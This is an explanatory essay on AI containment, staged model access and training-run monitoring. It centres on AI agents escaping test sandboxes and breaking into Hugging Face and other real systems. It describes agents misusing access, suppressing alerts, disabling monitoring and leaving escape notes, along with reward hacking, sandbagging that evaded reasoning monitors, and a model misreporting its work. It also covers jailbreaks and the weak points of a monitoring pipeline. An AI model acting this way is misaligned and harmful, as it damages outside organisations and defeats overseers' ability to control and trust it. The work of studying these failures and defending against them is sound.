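Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but decisions by people at OpenAI led to the attack. OpenAI trained the prototype to be persistent, gave the agents a service through which they could communicate, and let the test continue after the alert in June. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and they did so more often as training went on. By 27 June another escape was easy to foresee. OpenAI could have stopped the test without foreseeing that 700 agents would work together against a particular company, which was harder to predict.

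### Similar cases at other companies and in Australia

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude therefore didn't have to escape the test environment, and it mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

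In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of production data and continued after recognising that the target was real. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In the third, a newer research model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

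Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. METR has recorded 44 cases at the major developers in which an agent escaped from a test, falsified its results or did something its users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The Australian case is different because OpenAI had not asked the model to hack anything. In June, during training, an experimental model had to find how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figure, it gained unauthorised access to the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model didn't reach patient records. SMARTmania reports that the company apologised on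 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. By early October, the number of Australian institutions listed as affected had risen from four to five.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer understood it | When the public learned the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model posts its work on GitHub | 11 May or earlier | Soon afterwards | 20 July |
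| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's model enters the Medicare statistics service | June | Unknown | September |

OpenAI noticed the GitHub posting quickly but took more than two months to disclose it publicly. It was slow to understand what had happened with Hugging Face, but disclosed that incident quickly. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest cases and three more days to notify the two organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI had made the connection with help from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion either, Anthropic's cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

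### Whether the models themselves escaped

The incidents are strong evidence that a system on a company's servers can affect more than that company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments. Throughout the attack, however, the models themselves ran on OpenAI's chips and sent commands to computers elsewhere. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported a model copying its own weights to an outside server, which would have let it keep running after the company shut it down.

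The models also showed little sign of lasting aims. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise found no evidence that Claude had a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity dropped sharply on 12 July when many of their runs ended at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended, but OpenAI had not yet realised that there was an attack to stop.

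However, some of what the agents made outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. One run can therefore help the next escape even if no agent has a long-term plan, and switching off the agents doesn't remove what they left behind.

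### Whether limited internal use worked

OpenAI considers the long-running model an example of gradual deployment working. Its existing tests had missed the unwanted behaviour, but a small group of monitored users found it, and the company withdrew access before more people could use the model. This gave OpenAI real failures to build better tests from. An OpenAI employee known as Roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this set back its own research. OpenAI did this voluntarily, and a wider release would probably have exposed many more people to the same faults.

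OpenAI did not apply that lesson to its tests in time. It intentionally left its new deployment safeguards off during the July test to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have affected the measurement. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its work and tightened its monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

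On 20 September another internal agent left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for two hours before people intervened. Detection within minutes is a great improvement on nine days, but two hours is still a long time for agents that had gone from controlling one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several in under 13 hours. A monitor also has to keep working while the agents act. According to the Associated Press, the complaint says OpenAI reported in early October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

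## Staged access from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI could withdraw its long-running model because only a small group of its own staff had been using it. A developer can keep similar control over how customers use a model, as long as they send requests to its servers and never hold the weights. It can check who they are, refuse some requests, record the others and cut off anyone who breaks its rules. Staged access means using these powers to open a model to successively wider groups of users, with conditions at each step.

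### GPT-2 and structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but held back the full version because people could use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the smallest version at once and larger ones in May and August, while its staff and outside researchers looked for misuse. They found no strong evidence of it, and OpenAI published the full model in November. Two researchers from Brown University had already trained their own version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and released it in August.

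That delay lasted nine months, and OpenAI couldn't have reversed any step of the release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, described a more flexible approach in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer keeps the model and gives users a controlled way to interact with it. The controls have to prevent harmful uses and stop users from escaping the limits by modifying or copying the model. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in 2020 with GPT-3, which customers could reach only through its servers.

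Under structured access, a developer can loosen or tighten the rules after release, but everyone else has to accept them. This control mattered little when the best models wrote passable news stories, but became far more important once they could break into computers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's own developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of them without human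 guidance. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year.

The company therefore gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days.

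By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each in eight weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the slowest step, as code review had in Anthropic's own programming. The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards.

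Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the 200 partners would be one in a thousand. But Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a repair by one partner might protect a large part of the public.

On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. When a Fable user asked for risky help with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or made requests that looked like attempts to copy the model by training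 another one on its answers, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. These safeguards kept both attackers and defenders from using Fable 5 for much of this work, so they didn't have to tell the two apart. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged that they would also catch some legitimate work.

Fable 5 also gave users less help with building advanced AI, and at first it did so without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the system to notify users but kept the limit. The limit could help prevent a software feedback loop outside the company, but because it applies only to customers, it also protects Anthropic's lead.

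### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

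Officials gave no details in writing, but Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic had warned that narrower ones were unavoidable.

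The restrictions also cut off defenders. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency had been using Mythos 5 and lost access to it. On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations return to Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and work more closely with officials, according to MeriTalk. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) noted that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

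The episode shows that a government can cut off millions of users from a model on a company's servers within hours, which it couldn't do with published weights. It can also decide which of the company's own employees may use the model. But the order applied to two models that Anthropic had already announced, and officials can't restrict a model they don't know about.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

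OpenAI's release decisions follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. The development requirement partly addresses METR's complaint that companies tested for danger only when they were about to sell a product.

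In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks that exploit them. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule this out for GPT-6 Astra, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In one expert-led test, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.

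Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. The slow start was partly a precaution. OpenAI also needed time to add computing capacity for such a large model, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Altman apologised to frustrated users and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

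The version for ordinary customers can review code for security problems but refuses advanced work such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. People who need that work must apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described the programme's two levels, Blue for defenders and Red for red teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced functions first to a small group of testers and then to Blue members.

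On 5 November the company introduced a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of Red customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI said the new model outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra didn't refuse them, and had found at least 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. So a customer who got past Astra's refusals would still not have OpenAI's best hacking tool.

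Refusals are an imperfect barrier. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting at least one answer in ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough for an attack. OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches accounts for suspicious patterns. These layers add important protection, but a developer can maintain them only while the model stays on its servers.

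### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September, less than a month after the first Astra came out. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

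Vetting users would not have fixed either fault, because a hospital's security team with good intentions can still run an agent that goes beyond its instructions and misreports the result. OpenAI needed a better model, and it learned this from its own tests before customers had to discover it.

The decision to cancel the release is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under greater temptation. Altman described it as a normal product decision, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel. A model that followed its users' wishes perfectly but was dangerous in some other respect would be a much harder test. OpenAI also kept the weights, and hoped to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions.

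GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The model is available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

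Customers can now use a model with officially recognised ability in the kind of work that might start a software feedback loop. This improves openness but doesn't put customers on equal terms with OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, so the workforce from the first section, 50,000 copies writing 100 tokens a second, would cost $200 a second, or about $6.3 billion a year, before input charges. OpenAI pays only its own costs and can also use any models it has trained since.

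### From waiting lists to permissions

Google released its own frontier model in stages that autumn. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon for members of its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and limits use to approved teams. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds that members may not resell or share their access. Developers and paying subscribers got Argon on 13 October. The page title of Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described the model as "available for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that users of Google's free service still didn't have access.

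| Model | First outside access | Wider release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019, smallest version | November 2019, full weights | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, Glasswing partners | 9 June, as the related Fable 5 | 63 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, Fairwind members | 13 October, paying customers | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November, vetted organisations | 9 November, as Fable 5.2 | None |

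The gaps have become very short, and 13 days is not long enough for defenders to patch much. Developers now rely more on permissions. While everyone eventually got the same version of GPT-2, with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 two groups get the same underlying model on the same day but are allowed to do different things with it. Anthropic has set no date for ending that difference.

Anthropic has broadened those permissions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Business customers outside the vetting programme can also benefit from Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, which gives them one of the model's abilities without open-ended access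 to it. The price of Mythos has also fallen to about a third of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

### What each step reveals

The full ladder runs from a company's staff to the general public. Developers sometimes skip a step or take two at once.

| Who gets access | Recent example | What their use can reveal | What risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | OpenAI's long-running model | Faults that appear only in long, realistic tasks | Escapes from tests, theft of the weights, secret misuse by insiders |
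| Government testers | British tests of Mythos 5.2 | Errors in the company's own assessment | Officials learn of new ways to attack and may want to use them |
| Vetted partners | Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind | Flaws in important software, and legitimate work that the safeguards block | A dishonest employee or stolen login at any partner |
| Paying customers | GPT-6.2 Astra | New jailbreaks, and failures in a huge variety of work | Many more possible attackers, and many more agents running at once |
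| The public | Claude Fable 5.2 | Effects on ordinary people, and problems that independent researchers find | Almost anyone can look for a weakness, with little check on who they are |

Publishing the weights would be a further step, and the developer could not take it back.

Staged access works best when a fault is common enough for a small group to find and serious enough for the developer to notice. A jailbreak that only one person in a million would discover will probably appear only after millions of people have the model. Results from the early stages can also mislead. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often suspected that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the test.

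Astra presents a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to do badly on purpose, it could avoid detection by the systems that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra respected its limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary tests. But a company that uses test results to decide who gets access to a model needs to know whether the model was trying to do well on those tests.

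### The case for wider access

Security researchers have complained that restrictions meant to stop attackers mostly stop researchers instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Some researchers later said that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when commercial models refused to help it investigate OpenAI's agents. While the export controls were in force, Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that the only organisations being restricted were those that "desperately need to test their systems".

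This argument gets stronger as open models improve. Attackers can already download models about four months behind the best closed ones, so withholding the newest model may hurt defenders more than it hurts attackers. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

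Wider access also lets more people examine the model. A partner that uses Mythos to scan its code learns fairly little about whether Anthropic's claims about the model are true. Independent researchers are more likely to publish unwelcome findings, and don't risk losing a valuable commercial relationship by doing so. Open weights would allow the most scrutiny, since researchers could study the model's internal workings and no company or government could cut off their access.

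### The case for holding back

A temporary lead helps defenders because repairing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing and get millions of people to install it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have started work on thousands of unpatched flaws on the same day as the companies responsible for fixing them. Willison (2026), an independent software developer with no stake in Anthropic's sales, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that restricting access "sounds necessary to me".

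Even a four-month lead can be valuable if defenders use it well. Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 flaws in two months. The argument from open models is therefore a reason to get the tools to many more defenders quickly, but not to give them to attackers at the same time. Open release is also risky because nobody can undo it, whereas a developer that is too strict can relax its rules the next week, as Anthropic did with Fable.

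This case is much stronger for hacking than for AI abilities in general, because software flaws can be patched and it is reasonably easy to list the most important software suppliers. No comparable list exists of people who should get the best AI researcher or political strategist first, and no patch would make it safe for everyone else to have one later. A company that treated every powerful ability like hacking could keep its best model for itself and a few chosen partners indefinitely, giving a plausible safety reason each time. Its leaders would then have exclusive access that could help them seize power.

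### Who should choose the users

At present, developers mostly decide who gets access to their models. OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations about releases, but its leadership makes the final decision. The company may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it has promised to announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic vets its own applicants. Three of its 11 original Glasswing partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. There were good reasons to include them, since they run some of the most widely used software in the world, but a smaller competitor might understandably want somebody else to choose the partners.

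The US government did draw one up in June, but the result was not obviously fairer. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A foreign water company may be as vulnerable as an American one, but it has little influence in Washington.

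Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to do such work. Such a body could publish its entry criteria, answer applications by a fixed deadline and let rejected applicants appeal. In October, Anthropic instead expanded its own Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to create a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could give the companies common rules, but its founders would be the three companies with the most to gain from them.

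After the export order, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Mowshowitz wants several people, including the board and technical staff as well as senior managers, to have a veto over training, use and release. Both proposals would make a reckless release less likely, but they wouldn't help an outsider whom the company had refused, because they give no one the power to require a release.

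To reduce the developer's advantage, an independent body would need authority to grant access as well as deny it. It might require a company to let auditors, universities or a rival group of defenders use a model on the company's servers, under the same monitoring as other customers. This would let more groups use the model without distributing its weights. The developer would still run the hardware and could still give itself more copies and fewer restrictions, so the body would have to inspect internal use too. It would also need to know which models exist before the company announced them.

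## Monitoring training runs inside the developer

A model exists from the start of training, often months before it is ready for release, and at first only its developer can examine it. A safety test just before release comes too late if the model can do harm during training. The OpenAI model that got into the Medicare statistics service in June was in training at the time, and so was the one that contacted an outside chatbot in September.

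Training can also create the fault by rewarding workarounds, so a developer that checks only the finished model may find a behavior that has been developing for weeks. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggest that later safety training can fail to remove such behavior. By the end of the run, the company has also paid for all of it, which gives it a reason to judge the model leniently.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it compared already typically call for tests during training, as well as before and after deployment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about OpenAI's 2023 rules, notes that the company planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. A run that multiplied it by 100 would have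 needed at least six rounds of tests.

OpenAI's later rules focused more on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 required safeguards during development only for models with Critical abilities, and the company had never rated a model that high before Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied its risk assessment to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, when the risk came from a model getting around human oversight. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

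### What a developer can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, the model's average error in predicting text | Whether training is working, and roughly how fast the model is improving | Which abilities have improved, and much of the gain from reinforcement learning |
| Tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through a run | Whether a dangerous ability has appeared | Changes between checkpoints, and behaviour that differs outside tests |
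| The model's actions and the reasoning it writes down | Cheating or unauthorised access, and sometimes the plan behind it | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Network traffic and system logs | Connections that should not exist, whatever the model writes | Why the model made them |

During pretraining the model takes no actions, so the developer can monitor only the loss and the checkpoint tests. Reinforcement learning is the first stage at which a model can do damage. It also provides all four signals, because the model writes programs, runs them and often uses other software.

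A sudden jump in a model's ability would probably appear first in the loss or the checkpoint tests, while the model's actions and network traffic would give the earliest sign that people were losing control of it. OpenAI's new rules deal mainly with actions and traffic. A model that became far more capable but behaved perfectly would not set off alarms based on those two signals, and nobody outside the company would hear of it.

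### OpenAI's rules since August

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what the company had changed since the break-in. Before July, it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools, and the July attack began in a test.

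The new requirement covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended it to everything Astra does with tools. By November the company was also monitoring every internal deployment that involved tools.

Its system has several stages, for reasons a hypothetical example can show. Suppose agents complete a million tasks a day and ten involve a serious violation. A classifier that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless tasks would produce about 10,000 false alarms, a thousand for every real violation. If a better reviewer then cleared 99% of the harmless cases, 100 would remain, and an equally accurate third check would leave one. If each later check also passed on 95% of the real violations, staff would receive about nine of the ten. This calculation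 assumes that the stages make independent mistakes. If the monitoring models all miss the same kinds of violation, three stages may work little better than one.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the actual stages, as OpenAI explained them on 29 October:

1. Activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, flag anything that might be a problem. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the work they pass. If reviewers found two violations in that sample, there would probably be about 40 in all the work the probes had passed.
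2. An AI reviewer examines the agent's recent reasoning and its use of tools for deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. Some investigators look for security breaches, and others for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigator compares the agent's transcripts with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to alert a person.

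OpenAI sends frontier RL runs and staff use of Codex, its coding agent, to the AI reviewer without using the probes first. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn, and OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks.

The August rules contain two other 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something concerning. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff had looked into an alert and let the test continue.

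OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, though the figure varies a great deal. Monitoring the 50,000 copies in the first section would therefore take as much capacity as running 10,000 more. With a fixed stock of chips, the company could run only about 41,700 copies and would use the remaining sixth of its capacity to monitor them. With ρ = 0 in the production function used earlier, and no change in the chips available for experiments, that loss of labour would slow research by about 9%. This slowdown is modest for one company, but a rival that skipped monitoring would avoid it.

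### What stopped training, and what restarted it

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

In August OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. It also held back its largest planned RL run. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman, who had admitted that the unreleased models were misaligned to various degrees, said, "I think it is a good time to slow down." According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller runs and tests before it started the large run on 28 August. No outside body had to agree that the evidence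 was sufficient.

OpenAI stopped again after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. This time it paused training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services.

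One flaw found in the search of OpenAI's training environment was in Brotli, a data compression program that many other organisations also use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version.

OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

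The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in all. A typical model leads Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, so pausing for about half that time put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. However, the pauses didn't stop all of its research, and staff could use the time to prepare the next runs.

According to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in August and suspended outside cybersecurity tests. RL environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises. Anthropic later delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. It said this delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to a Greek report on OpenAI's proposals. Pausing an RL environment prevents a model from practising a dangerous task or misbehaving during it, while delaying pretraining postpones the arrival of a more capable model.

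### Safety cases before training

At the end of September, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case for frontier RL training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces its use to safety-critical industries. Besides listing the tests passed, the developer has to explain why those tests, together with the safeguards, justify going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to decisions about developing a model, including training it, and about deploying it.

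OpenAI's guidelines start with alignment. Developers should use AI agents and people to check the training tasks for ways to earn a reward dishonestly, and adjust the graders to penalise cheating. They should study earlier runs, measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the rates at which this would block further training. They should also test how the model behaves in the worst cases they can devise.

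The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends testing containment by having partly trained models attack the research environment, including every service a model could touch during training. Such testing would have been useful before July, when the agents got out through a shared service. The company also wants developers to store transcripts where nobody can later alter them, monitor runs as they happen, and have a way to pause a run automatically before it causes harm.

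A safety case also has to identify who is responsible. The guidelines described in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* call for an account of the remaining risks and for written dissents in which staff explain how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve the case. If something goes wrong, the company should find the cause, work out why the problem wasn't detected sooner and publish what it learned.

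OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Engineers can calculate the load at which a beam fails, but no comparable calculation predicts which new behaviors a model will acquire over the next month of training. The guidelines cover only RL training, not later use of the model by staff or customers.

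Mowshowitz thought that carrying out the whole list would be a great improvement but still wouldn't make it safe to train a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, since the worst one might not be on it. He also wanted developers to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if their safeguards blocked it. That seems sensible, because a blocked attempt is as much evidence about the model as a successful one, and counting only successes would make models in a good sandbox look well behaved.

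*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI enforces this through Control Room, a central system that gives each job an identification number and checks it whenever the job requests more output from a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explained how a model moves from research to release. In the research stage, the model stays in a sandbox on a cluster with no live internet connection. Next, OpenAI's staff can use it for practical work, and then people outside the company can get access. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

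Once the model moves to internal use, staff can give it access to more of the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to a Chinese account of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI then relies less on containment and more on the model's alignment, controls on its permissions, and live monitoring. A mistake in the review before internal use could be more dangerous than one just before release, because customers don't normally have access to OpenAI's own systems.

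OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may consider these decisions, and that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group can only make recommendations. The committee has more independence, but no one outside OpenAI has to approve a run. In Britain's nuclear industry, by contrast, an operator writes the safety case and a government regulator decides whether to accept it.

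### How well the monitoring has worked

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying recorded activity from the July attack. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. People could have stopped the agents in that time.

However, OpenAI had strengthened the system after studying this same incident, which probably made the replay an easier test than a new attack would be. The replay also apparently measured the time from the July escape, although the agents had first reached the internet in May. Better alerts would have helped, but a replay can't show whether people would have acted on them. A stronger test would use new attacks designed by outsiders and count false alarms as well as misses.

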